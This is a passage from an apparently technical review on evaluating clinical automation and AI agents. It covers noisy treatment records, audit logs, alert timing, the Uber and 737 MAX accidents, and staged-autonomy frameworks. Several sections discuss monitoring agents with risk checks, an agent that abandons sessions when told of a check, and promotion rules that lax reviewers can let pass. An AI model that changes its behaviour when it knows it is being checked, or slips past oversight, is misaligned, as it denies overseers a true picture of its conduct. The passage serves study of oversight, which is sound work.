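Most old records were never checked against what was done at the bedside. Bian and colleagues developed LURE (Learning from the Unseen: Robust Estimator), an off-policy evaluation method that allows for errors in the recorded actions. It uses the recorded action, the patient's next measurements and the outcome to infer which action was probably taken.

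The inference uses Bayes' rule. Let b be the share of similar patients who receive the drug, and let m, q and r be the probabilities of seeing this record, these next measurements and this outcome if the patient received it. With b′, m′, q′ and r′ as the corresponding values for patients who didn't receive it:

probability that the patient received the drug = b m q r / (b m q r + b′ m′ q′ r′)

Suppose that half of similar patients receive the drug and 90% of records are right. Blood pressure rises in 80% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones, and recovery is 55% with the drug and 25% without. If the record shows that a patient received the drug, but his pressure didn't rise and he didn't recover, the calculation is:

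0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.45 / (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.75) ≈ 57%

Based on the record alone, this patient was 90% likely to have been treated, but LURE counts the patient as 57% treated and 43% untreated. In practice, nobody knows the probabilities in advance, so LURE starts with a guess about who received the drug, uses it to estimate the probabilities, uses those to improve the guess, and repeats until the results settle. It then estimates how patients would do under a new treatment rule.

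The method depends on four main assumptions:

- The old data include every action that the new rule would take, in the situations where it would take it.
- The real action affects the record, the next measurements and the outcome.
- Among patients in the same condition who received the same treatment, the three clues are independent of one another.
- The record is more likely to show treatment when the patient received it than when he didn't.

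The third assumption will often fail in intensive care. If a patient starts to bleed, his next blood pressure and his outcome will both be worse, whatever treatment he had. LURE could wrongly count these as two separate signs that he never received the drug. Errors in the record may also depend on what happens after the dose, because a nurse is more likely to chart it late if the patient gets worse. The method allows for errors being more common when a patient is already very ill, but not for errors that depend on what happens later.

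LURE can tolerate errors in some of its statistical models, but not errors in these assumptions. Like ordinary off-policy evaluation, it also needs the records to contain the reasons for the doctors' choices.

#### The simulations and the sepsis data

Bian and colleagues tested LURE on three simulated problems in which between 5% and 30% of the recorded actions were wrong. Its 95% confidence intervals included the true value in 91% to 98% of the repetitions, while methods that assumed the record was correct gave biased estimates. These are good results, but the simulations favoured the method. Errors were equally common in every situation. In one problem, balancing a pole on a cart, the researchers also changed the usual rules so that the action directly affected every measurement and the reward, which makes it easier to infer the action actually taken.

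They then used records of 500 intensive care stays with sepsis, each with 20 decision points, to evaluate rules for giving intravenous fluid. The outcome was the SOFA score, which runs from 0 to 24 and is higher when more organs are failing. The paper reports discounted totals, in which each later score counts for 10% less than the one before. Dividing the totals by ten turns them into weighted average scores:

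| Rule | Average score if the record is trusted (95% confidence interval) | Average score with LURE (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Always give fluid | 6.63 (6.38–6.88) | 6.21 (6.02–6.40) |
| Give fluid if the score is 3 or more | 6.69 (6.43–6.96) | 6.59 (6.43–6.75) |
| Never give fluid | 6.72 (6.24–7.19) | 6.86 (6.70–7.02) |

The standard method finds almost no difference between the rules, while LURE finds that always giving fluid is about 0.65 points better than never giving it. Possible recording errors can therefore change the conclusion, as Bian and colleagues say. But nobody knows which patients actually received fluid, so the data can't show which method is more accurate.

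LURE's answer warrants caution. Its confidence intervals are narrower than the standard method's even though it treats the recorded actions as less reliable, so some of that precision probably comes from its assumptions. The analysis also included only stays with complete data for all 20 decision points, which left out patients who died or went home sooner. Finally, the analysis treated a small drip and a large, rapid infusion as the same action, although too much fluid can harm patients.

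Researchers at a hospital with good pump data could test LURE properly by running it on the orders alone, then comparing its estimates with what the pumps delivered.

### What a usable record contains

A better record would make much of this guesswork unnecessary. For the dose increase in the running example, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Who or what writes it | Problem if it is missing |
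|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Raise norepinephrine from 4 to 6, 02:10:00, with the software version | The decision software | Nobody can count the suggestions that staff rejected |
| Approver | The nurse, 02:10:40 | The login system | Nobody can tell whether a person agreed to this change |
| Command | Set the rate to 6, 02:10:41 | The controller | A software fault looks like a pump fault |
| Independent confirmation | Flow at the new rate, 02:10:45 | The pump's flow sensor | A failed command looks like a change in dose |
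| Effect | Blood pressure up from 58 to 66, 02:16 | The arterial line | Nobody can tell whether the pressure rose |

Each entry needs an author, because mixing up authors spoiled HAL's records. It also needs both the time of the event and the time it was recorded. If a nurse changes the dose at 02:10 and charts it at 03:00, a single time will either hide the delay or put the change 50 minutes late.

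A check on whether an action took effect should be able to return "unknown" as well as true or false. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes running such a check after each of an agent's actions, reading the state of the system without changing it. "Unknown" is useful because a database can take a few seconds to update. If an agent pays a refund, can't see it yet and concludes that the payment failed, it may pay the customer twice.

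*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a rule depends on something the log never records, nobody can tell from the log whether the system followed the rule. For example, a hospital may require a nurse's approval for any dose above 8 micrograms a minute. If the log has no field for the approver, it can't show whether a nurse approved the dose, however many entries it has. Nian and colleagues also want logs to include blocked attempts and retries. If a person approved an email before an agent sent it, a reviewer would judge the email differently after seeing in the log that a safety check had blocked an earlier version.

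They recommend protecting the entries from later changes, for example by linking each one mathematically to the one before. In their test, checking actions before they ran and keeping a protected record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, which is too little to matter for a refund or a change of dose. Protecting the entries would prevent the problem of overwritten orders, but it can't correct an entry that was false from the start.

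Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, considers whether a log can show that a person could have stopped an action. A log of commands alone can't, even if nobody has tampered with it, because it doesn't show who had the authority to intervene at that moment or how much time they had. For instance, if the controller needed approval only above 8 micrograms a minute, the nurse's login at the start of her shift doesn't show that she could have prevented an increase from 4 to 6. Janssen plans to test how well experts can answer such questions from different kinds of record but has not reported results.

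#### The logging duty in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to keep the logs. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The second group should include most of the medical devices discussed here.

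The Act requires logs for purposes such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in use, but it lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. It doesn't explicitly require a pump controller's log to distinguish a command from a confirmed change in dose. Janssen argues that a log can comply with the wording of Article 12 and still be useless as evidence for the human oversight that Article 14 requires. A hospital that wants the pump's own confirmation in the log should therefore require it in the purchase contract.

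## Timing: measurements and accident reports

The right action can still come too late. If a patient's organs have been short of blood since 02:05 and a nurse raises the norepinephrine dose at 02:10, the treatment may fail even if every log entry is accurate. An evaluator needs to know how long each step takes and how long the patient can wait.

### A time budget

The intervention window is the period in which an action can still change the outcome. Five intervals have to fit inside it:

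detection + notice + decision + execution + onset of effect ≤ time until the action no longer helps

Detection is the time from the first change in the patient to the software's output, and notice is the time from that output until a person sees it. The last interval is the time the drug takes to work.

Suppose the patient's pressure starts to fall at 02:00 and harm begins at 02:12. Everything needed to prevent harm then has to happen within 12 minutes. The times below are invented and are given in minutes and seconds.

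| | Alert | Recommendation | Decision | Actuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 2:00 | 2:00 | 2:00 | 2:00 |
| Notice | 3:00 | 3:00 | 3:00 | – |
| Decision | 2:00 | 0:40 | – | – |
| Execution | 1:00 | 1:00 | 1:00 | 0:05 |
| Onset of effect | 5:00 | 5:00 | 5:00 | 5:00 |
| Total | 13:00 | 11:40 | 11:00 | 7:05 |
| Time to spare | −1:00 | 0:20 | 1:00 | 4:55 |

The alert comes a minute too late to help. A recommendation shortens the nurse's thinking time, but she still has to notice it. When the system makes the decision, she still has to see the order before she can set the pump. Only actuation, where the system sets the pump itself, removes the wait for a person.

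Detection and the onset of the drug's effect together take seven minutes at every stage. Automation shortens neither, but better prediction can shorten detection. If the software detected the danger three minutes before the pressure began to fall, the total time with an alert would drop from 13 minutes to 8, almost as short as with the controller.

Average times can hide how often a system succeeds. Suppose the nurse notices the screen after one minute 80% of the time and after 11 minutes the rest of the time, when she is with another patient. Her average is still three minutes. Both the alert and the recommendation now succeed 80% of the time, even though the alert's average total time is too long and the recommendation's is short enough. Switching from the alert to the recommendation would save 80 seconds per patient without changing any outcomes. The hospital would do better to investigate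 the 11-minute delays.

### Hours of warning that come too late

Studies of alerts usually report lead time before a recorded event, such as the moment when a patient meets the criteria for sepsis. Staff may have recognised the problem long before that. Let A be the time of the alert, R the time when staff recognise the problem and E the time of the event:

E − A = (R − A) + (E − R)

If a doctor orders blood cultures at 14:00, the alert sounds at 15:00 and the patient meets the criteria at 20:00, the lead time is five hours. That is the six hours between the doctor's recognition of the problem and the event, minus the one hour between recognition and the alert. Because the alert sounded after recognition, it gave the doctor no new information.

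In *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) use this identity to show that a good result can be misleading. In their proof, a doctor becomes concerned about exactly those patients who will later have a complication, and takes an action that appears in the record. The software then reads the record and issues alerts for the same patients. Its AUC is a perfect 1, and its lead time before the complication can be arbitrarily long, but every alert comes after the doctor's action.

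The usual check for leaked information would not catch this, because it looks for data that the software could not have had at the time, such as a discharge diagnosis. Here the doctor's action was already in the record, so using it was legitimate. But it is wrong to assume that the software would do as well before anyone had become concerned.

Records contain a lot of this second-hand judgement. Yang and colleagues cite an analysis of about 42.9 million hospital stays. Its models used only administrative data and the care team's activity, without laboratory results, vital signs or notes, yet their accuracy came close to that published for models that used the full record.

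#### When did the doctor know?

Nobody can observe when a doctor first becomes worried, so researchers need a substitute, such as the first note that mentions sepsis, the first test order or the first treatment. Using a later event makes the software look better. Suppose a doctor orders cultures at 14:00 and antibiotics at 15:30. An alert at 15:00 is an hour late if measured against the cultures, but half an hour early if measured against the antibiotics. Yang and colleagues recommend choosing the measure before the analysis and repeating the analysis with plausible alternatives.

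They also propose a stricter test for software that claims to recognise a change in a patient before the staff do. Reviewers look at the record as it stood at successive times, without seeing what happened later, and judge whether the change was recognisable yet. If they say no at 02:00 and yes at 06:00, it became recognisable between those times. If the doctor orders tests at 10:00, an alert at 07:00 counts as recognition three hours ahead of the order, while an alert at 01:00 is a prediction. An alert at 04:00 could be either. The article is a viewpoint and doesn't apply the test to any patients, and paying qualified reviewers to read the same records several times would be expensive.

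Clinicians can recognize sepsis long before the recorded event. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read case descriptions based on eight real patients. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8). An alert five hours before the patient met the definition would therefore have come, on average, two hours after these clinicians wanted to start treatment. However, the survey used only eight cases, and doctors may spot sepsis sooner when reading a short description than when working on a busy ward.

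### Testing sepsis alerts before treatment began

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much timing matters in evaluating the first version of Epic's sepsis model. They used 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. They treated the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (which can show that tissues are short of oxygen) as a sign that staff already suspected sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, such a sign came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

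They then calculated the model's accuracy three times, leaving out more of the later predictions each time:

| Predictions included | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged stays with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, about 5% of the flagged stays involved sepsis, which is no better than flagging stays at random.

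The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 doesn't measure exactly how far the model relied on doctors' suspicions. Like many such studies, the study counted only the highest score from each stay before the cut-off. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours, while a patient without sepsis could have several days of scores. Cutting the record earlier worsens this imbalance, which may explain how the AUC fell below 0.5. Yang and colleagues give a similar warning about comparing results before and after such a cut.

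An alert that follows a doctor's first order can still be useful, for example if the antibiotics are delayed. Epic replied to the study by saying that other organisations had published evidence that the model benefits patients, Becker's Hospital Review reported. Those studies measure something different, so both results could be right.

#### The second version does better

Wong, Currey and colleagues ran a similar check on the second version. When they counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUC fell only slightly, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90 across the four health systems. The first version used antibiotics as an input, which may explain part of the second version's improvement.

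The lead times changed more than the accuracy did, at least in one place:

| Health system | Median lead before sepsis criteria | Median lead before staff's first order |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 7.3 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 10.3 hours | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 1.9 hours | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 4.2 hours | 3.2 hours |

Oregon has the longest lead time in the first column, but its lead time in the second is less than half of Michigan's. For a quarter of the correct alerts in Oregon, the lead over staff was roughly zero.

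The second column is hard to interpret because staff could see these alerts. If a doctor responds to an alert at once and orders a culture, the measured lead over staff will be a few minutes. If she ignores it and works out the problem herself six hours later, the lead will be six hours. A more effective alert can therefore have a shorter measured lead. A silent trial avoids this problem because staff don't see the alerts.

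Dutta and colleagues had such a trial and used it to repeat Kamran and colleagues' analysis. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUC didn't fall when they counted only predictions made before the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics. But they had already dated the onset of sepsis from the first culture or antibiotics, so the new cut-off removed very few predictions. When they counted only predictions made before the first lactate order, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

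That is still much better than the first version's result at Michigan, though the two studies defined sepsis differently. Together, the studies suggest that the second version can identify some patients before doctors act, and that hospitals should ask how long before the first order it alerts, as well as how long before sepsis.

A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms, but it also delays warnings, because a patient whose risk rises gradually will reach a score of 5 before a score of 8. Becker's Hospital Review described a study of Epic's model that used data from 2019 and 2020. In that study, the model at its highest thresholds was more accurate than simpler sepsis scores but less timely.

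### Too early, in time or too late

An alert can come too early as well as too late. If it sounds before there is good evidence of a problem, it will often be wrong, and staff may have forgotten it by the time they need it. In *FLUID*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026) offer a way to score both kinds of mistake. They studied recordings of people doing practical tasks, such as making coffee, while an instructor watched through a camera and gave spoken advice. For each piece of unprompted advice, they marked the first sign that it might be needed, the moment there was enough evidence to be sure, and the last moment it would still be useful.

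A system that gives the right advice at time t scores between 0 and 1:

- Between the first sign and sufficient evidence, the score is 1 − 0.7 × ((evidence − t) / (evidence − first sign))².
- From then until the latest useful moment, it is √cos(90° × (t − evidence) / (latest − evidence)).
- At any other time, or if the advice is wrong, it is 0.

Suppose someone reaches for the hot water at 10 seconds without having put in a coffee filter. By 20 seconds she is clearly about to pour, and at 50 seconds it is too late. A warning at 20 seconds scores 1. One at 15 seconds scores 0.83, one at 35 seconds scores 0.84, and one at 47 seconds scores 0.40. After 20 seconds, the score falls slowly at first and then steeply as the delay grows.

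To check the timing rules, three researchers rated how appropriate each of 79 pieces of advice would have been if given in the same words at six different moments. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.83 with a simple version of the score, compared with 0.65 for a rule based only on whether the advice fell inside the window. The curve's exact shape comes from the same ratings, so it needs checking with other people and tasks.

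On unprompted advice, every AI system in the main comparison averaged below 0.07, while the human instructors scored above 0.88. These scores exaggerate the gap, because the annotators set the time windows based on what those same instructors did. A system that gave different but equally good advice would score zero.

The score also does not separate knowing when to speak from knowing what to say. In another test on one of the two sets of recordings, Zhao, Peng and colleagues made two systems speak when advice was due. The score of Google's Gemini 3.8 Live rose from 0.063 to 0.259, and that of JoyAI rose from 0.023 to 0.127. Poor timing was therefore a large part of the problem, but the systems usually failed to say the right thing even at the right moment.

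A system can also raise its score by talking constantly. When the researchers replaced part of their own system with a simpler component that decided directly whether to speak, its score for unprompted advice on those recordings rose from 0.046 to 0.119. But it made about 15 unprompted remarks a minute instead of 1.3. Only 2% were correct and well timed, and more than 60% repeated something it had already said. For the same reason, a timing score for a hospital alert would need to be reported with a count of false alarms.

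#### The window depends on who acts

The latest useful moment for the software's output is the time when harm begins minus the time taken by all the steps that follow the output, so it depends on more than the patient. For the patient whose pressure starts to fall at 02:00, an alert has to sound by 02:01 because the nurse's response and the drug's effect take another 11 minutes. The automatic pump can start as late as just before 02:07.

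If the readings don't provide enough evidence until 02:02, no alert can be both justified and useful. The hospital would have to accept more false alarms or get the nurse to respond faster. The controller has nearly five minutes to spare. The hospital could have the software use that time to take more readings and rule out a faulty sensor, or to show the nurse the planned change and give her three minutes to object. Either would make automatic control safer, as long as the delay fits within the window.

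### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). According to the NTSB's case page, the car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at 45 mph as it approached the crash site.

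Uber's self-driving software spent most of the available time on detection. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that the software kept reclassifying the pedestrian and treated her as a new object each time. It therefore lost track of her earlier movement and couldn't calculate that a collision was likely. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports that the software did not identify her as a bicycle moving into the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the crash, too late to brake safely and avoid her.

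The car could still have slowed down, but a function called action suppression delayed braking when there was no time to spare. Uber's engineers had added the function to prevent unnecessary emergency manoeuvres. That is a reasonable aim, since a car that brakes hard for a plastic bag may cause a crash behind it.

A car at 45 mph covers about 24 metres in 1.2 seconds. On a dry road, it needs about 29 metres to stop if it slows by 7 metres per second every second. By this rough calculation, full braking 1.2 seconds before the collision would have reduced the speed at impact to about 18 mph, and braking a second later would have reduced it only to about 42 mph. Real brakes take a moment to reach full force, so 18 mph is somewhat optimistic, but the difference would still be large.

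An evaluator who tested the parts separately, without adding up their times, could have missed this danger. The delay would look good in a test that counts false braking, and the detection software might look acceptable in a test that measures only whether it eventually recognises an obstacle.

#### The person who was supposed to take over

Uber's test car also had a human operator, whose job was to step in. According to METRO Magazine, the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Police in Tempe had found that the operator was watching a television programme. There was therefore probably enough time for someone already watching the road to decide and brake, but not for an operator who first had to turn her attention back to it.

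Uber could have discovered this problem before the crash. Its managers could review the operators' behaviour after each trip but rarely did, and the company had removed a second operator from the car. Reviewing a sample of ordinary trips would have given Uber an estimate of how often operators were looking at the road, which it needed to know before relying on them.

A test of whether drivers can take over should record how much warning they had, how quickly they responded and how well they drove afterwards. A driver who grabs the wheel after two seconds and swerves into the next lane has a better reaction time than one who takes four seconds, checks her mirror and brakes smoothly. The test should also come as a surprise after a long uneventful period, as a real emergency would.

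### The assumed pilot response in the 737 MAX

In Tempe, the company relied on a person's attention without checking it. The assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX also relied on assumptions about people, in this case how pilots would respond if the aircraft's automatic flight control software, MCAS, went wrong. MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It did so when it shouldn't have on two flights that crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019.

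The NTSB took part in both investigations and examined Boeing's hazard assessments in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and respond to an unintended MCAS action in a particular way. The NTSB found that the pilots in the accidents did not respond that way.

One reason may be that they faced several warnings at once. The report, as quoted in Aerospace America, found that multiple alerts can increase pilots' workload, and that the combination didn't prompt the accident pilots to carry out the correct procedure immediately. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions but didn't clearly explain how to account for several alerts. The NTSB recommended tests that include every alert the crew might see and hear during the failure.

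In intensive care, a blocked arterial line can give a false low blood pressure reading, and the pump controller will then start raising the dose. The nurse may hear a low-pressure alarm, a warning about signal quality and a message from the pump. The low-pressure alarm makes the higher dose seem right. A test that gives her only a clear warning of a blocked line will underestimate how long she takes to stop the pump in practice.

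Stopping a wrong action has its own time limit. Suppose the pump's response to the false reading would bring the patient's real pressure to a dangerous level after nine minutes, and the drug keeps working for four minutes after the pump stops. The nurse then has five minutes to stop the pump. If she needs the same three minutes to notice, two to decide and one to act, she is a minute late. With automation, treatment no longer depends on how fast she responds, but the hospital's safety plan still does.

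Lowering the maximum rate at which the pump can raise the dose would give the nurse more time, but it would also slow treatment when the reading is correct. The pump could also hold its present rate whenever the signal looks doubtful. An evaluator can test these choices by blocking the line in a simulator without warning the nurse and measuring the time until she stops the pump.

### What an earlier stop would have prevented

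After an accident, people ask whether stopping the system earlier would have prevented it. An organisation considering a stricter safety check may ask the same question about thousands of old records. The answer depends on whether the harm happened before or after the check would have stopped the system.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *AGENT-RISK* for software agents, using a second model to give each of the agent's proposed actions a risk score. In one of their examples, an agent takes four actions with scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. A check that ends the session at any score above 0.94 would stop it just before the third action. That would prevent harm from the fourth action but not from the second. A log that records only that the session ended in harm doesn't show which of these actions caused it.

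Collecting more records that lack timing doesn't narrow the estimate of how much harm a new check would prevent. Suppose 10 of 100 sessions caused harm, and the check would have stopped 8 of those 10 at some point. If the records don't show whether each stop would have come before the harm, the number of harmful sessions under the new check could be anything from 2 to 10. With 10,000 sessions in the same proportions, it could be anything from 200 to 1,000.

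Zhao, Xu and colleagues measured the effect of the missing information in 300 sessions in which an agent worked on computer tasks. When the log recorded harm at each step, they could say with 95% confidence that a check of this kind would leave harm in at most 6.4% of sessions. Without that field, the upper bound rose to 15.9%. A company that accepts harm in at most 10% of sessions could approve the same check for the same agent with the first log but not with the second.

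#### If the agent can try again

Some checks refuse an action and let the agent try something else. Old logs from an agent that never met a refusal can't show what it would do next. Zhao, Xu and colleagues therefore saved the state of the test computer before risky actions, and later restarted the agent from those points with the check in place. They compared the results with live tests of two such checks:

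| | Harm possible according to the log alone | Estimate after restarting the agent | Live test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 24.4% to 34.5% | 27.9% | 28.8% |
| Second check | 10.0% to 45.1% | 15.8% | 16.5% |

They had decided in advance to approve a check only if they could be confident that harm was at most 25% and that the agent still completed at least 37% of its tasks. They couldn't decide on either check from the log alone. With the restarts, they approved the second check and rejected the first, as they would have done after the live tests. If they had assumed that each refusal ended the session, they would have estimated harm at just under 25% for the first check and approved it by mistake.

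These estimates assume that the agent behaves the same way until the check first intervenes. That assumption can fail if the agent has information about the check. When the agent's instructions mentioned the check, the agent abandoned 181 of 400 sessions, more than the estimate from the old logs.

The method is harder to apply to a patient. Zhao, Xu and colleagues assume that a stop ends the session as a failure but causes no further harm, which is reasonable for an agent in a test computer. But stopping a norepinephrine pump can make the patient's blood pressure collapse, so an evaluator would have to include the harm from the stop itself. The evaluator also cannot return a patient to her condition at 02:10 and try again, except in a simulation.

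## Proposed frameworks for staged autonomy

Under staged autonomy, an organisation gives a system more authority in steps, often starting with a silent trial, and each step depends on evidence from the one before. Hospitals have good reason to give a system authority slowly, because they can't rerun a treatment that went wrong. The proposed frameworks differ mainly in what they require before a system gets more authority. Some rely on expert judgement or an outside certificate, and others on how often people correct the system or how long it has run without an accident.

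### Judgement and certificates

Zabolotnii and colleagues leave the decision to judgement. At the first level of their clinical scheme, a language model compares the output of fixed medical rules with the patient's record and flags any inconsistencies. At the second level, it can also suggest changes, rank cases for review and help prepare messages, but people review its output. At the third level, it can take a limited direct part in the clinic's work in clearly defined situations, under continued supervision.

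Zabolotnii and colleagues propose that each increase in a system's autonomy must be justified by accumulated evidence, stable behaviour, risk control and the results of human review. They set no numerical thresholds for the levels, so two hospitals with identical records could both follow the scheme and reach opposite decisions. They also recommend extra checks on the most clinically important findings, because some errors do much more harm than others. A hospital could apply the same idea when deciding whether to increase a system's autonomy, by counting dangerous errors separately from trivial ones.

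Shujaat (2026), in *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, divides the range more finely:

| Level | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing on its own | Staff manage the appointment book |
| 1 | Highlights findings or saves time | Marking possible problems on an X-ray |
| 2 | Recommends, and the dentist approves or rejects | A proposed design for a crown |
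| 3 | Carries out a set task that the dentist starts | A robot that guides an implant along an approved path |
| 4 | Plans and runs work with several steps, and passes on exceptions | Planning aligners and preparing their manufacture (emerging or prototype) |
| 5 | Runs the whole process within narrow limits | An unstaffed screening unit (hypothetical) |

Shujaat rates each function separately, so one product can be at Level 1 when it reads an X-ray and Level 3 when it guides a drill. The appropriate level also depends on the patient. Children move more during scans and their teeth are still changing, so a function that is safe at Level 3 in adults may need closer supervision in children. Shujaat describes the scheme as conceptual and notes that it has not been empirically validated or gone through a formal consensus process.

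Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by what is left for the user to do:

1. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help.
2. A collaborator shares the planning and the tasks, and can take over at any time.
3. A consultant gives advice and preferences but may have no way to take over directly.
4. An approver steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs permission for an important action.
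5. An observer can read the log and switch the agent off, but can't otherwise change what it does.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" treats autonomy as a design choice, since a developer can require even a very capable agent to get permission before every action. It proposes that an outside body issue a certificate stating the highest level of autonomy at which a particular agent may run in a particular environment. The developer would submit the agent with evidence that it stays at or below that level, and the outside body would run its own tests. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the agent got a new tool or moved to a different environment.

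Feng, McDonald and Zhang suggest finding an agent's level by testing it first without help, then with approvals, then with advice, and so on until its success rate reaches a chosen threshold. In a hypothetical example, an agent completes 80% of its tasks alone, 88% with approvals and 94% with advice. A threshold of 90% would require the user to be a consultant. At 85%, the user would only have to be an approver, but 12% of tasks would still fail. The threshold therefore has to reflect how serious a failure would be, which differs greatly between a literature search and a drug order.

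Neither the certificates nor the test has been tried. A certificate would limit how independently an agent works, but it would not prove that the agent works safely. Feng, McDonald and Zhang point out that an agent that can do something harmful after one simple approval may be about as risky as one that needs no approval.

### The Digital Apprentice

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives much more explicit rules. Weber and Taneja, who work at the company Pheo, propose a framework for software agents that learn how a particular professional works. An agent has separate authority for each skill, so it might send appointment reminders by itself while a doctor still approves its letters to patients.

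| Tier | What the agent may do | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Observe only | Learn from people's work, without producing anything | Guides what it learns |
| Sandbox | Write drafts in isolation | Reviews every draft before it takes effect |
| Draft | Prepare outputs for use | Approves each output before it has an outside effect |
| Autonomous | Carry out the skill alone | Steps in only for exceptions |

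After a set number of observation sessions, a person can move the agent into the sandbox without further tests. Each later promotion depends on the correction rate, which is the share of outputs that a person had to correct. Weber and Taneja calculate it over a window, meaning a fixed number of outputs in a row, and set four conditions:

1. The correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
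2. The rate is no higher than a set limit.
3. If the organisation has a validated way to score quality automatically, a set share of the outputs reach the required score.
4. A person explicitly authorises the promotion.

Suppose each window contains 50 letters, the limit is 5%, and a doctor corrects 10, 8, 5 and then 2 letters in four successive windows. The correction rate has fallen from 20% to 4%, so the agent meets the first two conditions. If it also passes any quality test, the doctor may promote it but doesn't have to.

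The software demotes a skill automatically, without anyone's permission, if the correction rate rises above a second limit or if new cases look too unlike the earlier ones. To regain its authority, the skill must meet all the conditions again, including a new authorisation. This asymmetry is sensible because keeping a person involved for too long mostly wastes time, while removing them too early can cause harm.

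#### Gaps in the promotion rule

Under the first condition, an agent that needs no corrections in any of the four windows can't be promoted, because its rate hasn't fallen. An agent can also pass by luck, because if its true correction rate stays at 4%, one window of 50 letters will have fewer corrections than another about 40% of the time. The second condition is also weaker than it looks, because 2 corrections in 50 letters are compatible with a true rate of up to about 12%. Larger windows would help with both problems, and the organisation could waive the first condition for agents whose rate is already very low.

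A more serious problem is that the correction rate depends on how carefully the reviewer checks, as well as on how accurate the agent is. Suppose an agent consistently makes a mistake in 10% of its letters. At first the doctor catches 90% of the mistakes, so the correction rate is 9%. Some months later she is skimming and catches only 30%, so the rate falls to 3%. The agent now meets the first two conditions, although its letters have not improved.

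Weber and Taneja recognise this danger and recommend monitoring how carefully reviewers work by occasionally planting mistakes. If the doctor catches 6 of 20 planted mistakes, a correction rate of 3% suggests a true error rate of about 10%. But their promotion formula doesn't include this check, so an organisation could follow the formula exactly without doing the check.

Who authorises the promotion also matters. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes people who correct individual outputs from those who monitor a system's behaviour over many cases. Promotion is a decision about behaviour over many cases. If the doctor who has stopped reading the letters also authorises the promotion, her approval adds very little oversight.

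The demotion rule may lose its main source of information once an agent works alone, which is when the rule matters most. People then see only the exceptions, so they will make fewer corrections even if the agent makes just as many mistakes. Someone would have to keep reviewing a random sample of the agent's work for the correction rate to reflect its error rate at this tier.

Weber and Taneja ran a small pilot, using 40 to 60 prompts per condition and a language model to score quality. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 (out of 1) after the system organised the professional's methods and style into reference material. When the topics changed, the score fell to 0.930, and a different way of generating answers brought it back to 0.957. The pilot had no confidence intervals or significance tests. It tested the scoring and the recovery from a change of topic, but not the promotion and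 demotion rules.

### Promotion after hundreds of clean runs

*Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes a simpler criterion for self-driving laboratories, in which AI plans experiments and robots carry them out. At Level 2 of the framework's six levels, a person continuously monitors the system. At Level 3, the system works alone within strict limits, with a person on standby. The system moves from Level 2 to Level 3 once it has completed enough operations without an incident, "typically hundreds", to support its safety claims statistically. An incident or a broken limit automatically returns it to a lower level, and it can advance again only after people have found the cause and verified the correction.

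Hundreds of clean runs sound reassuring, but they establish less than one might expect. If each run independently has a probability p of failing, the probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at 20 runs a day |
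|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 5 days |
| 300 | 1% | 15 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5 months |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 4 years |

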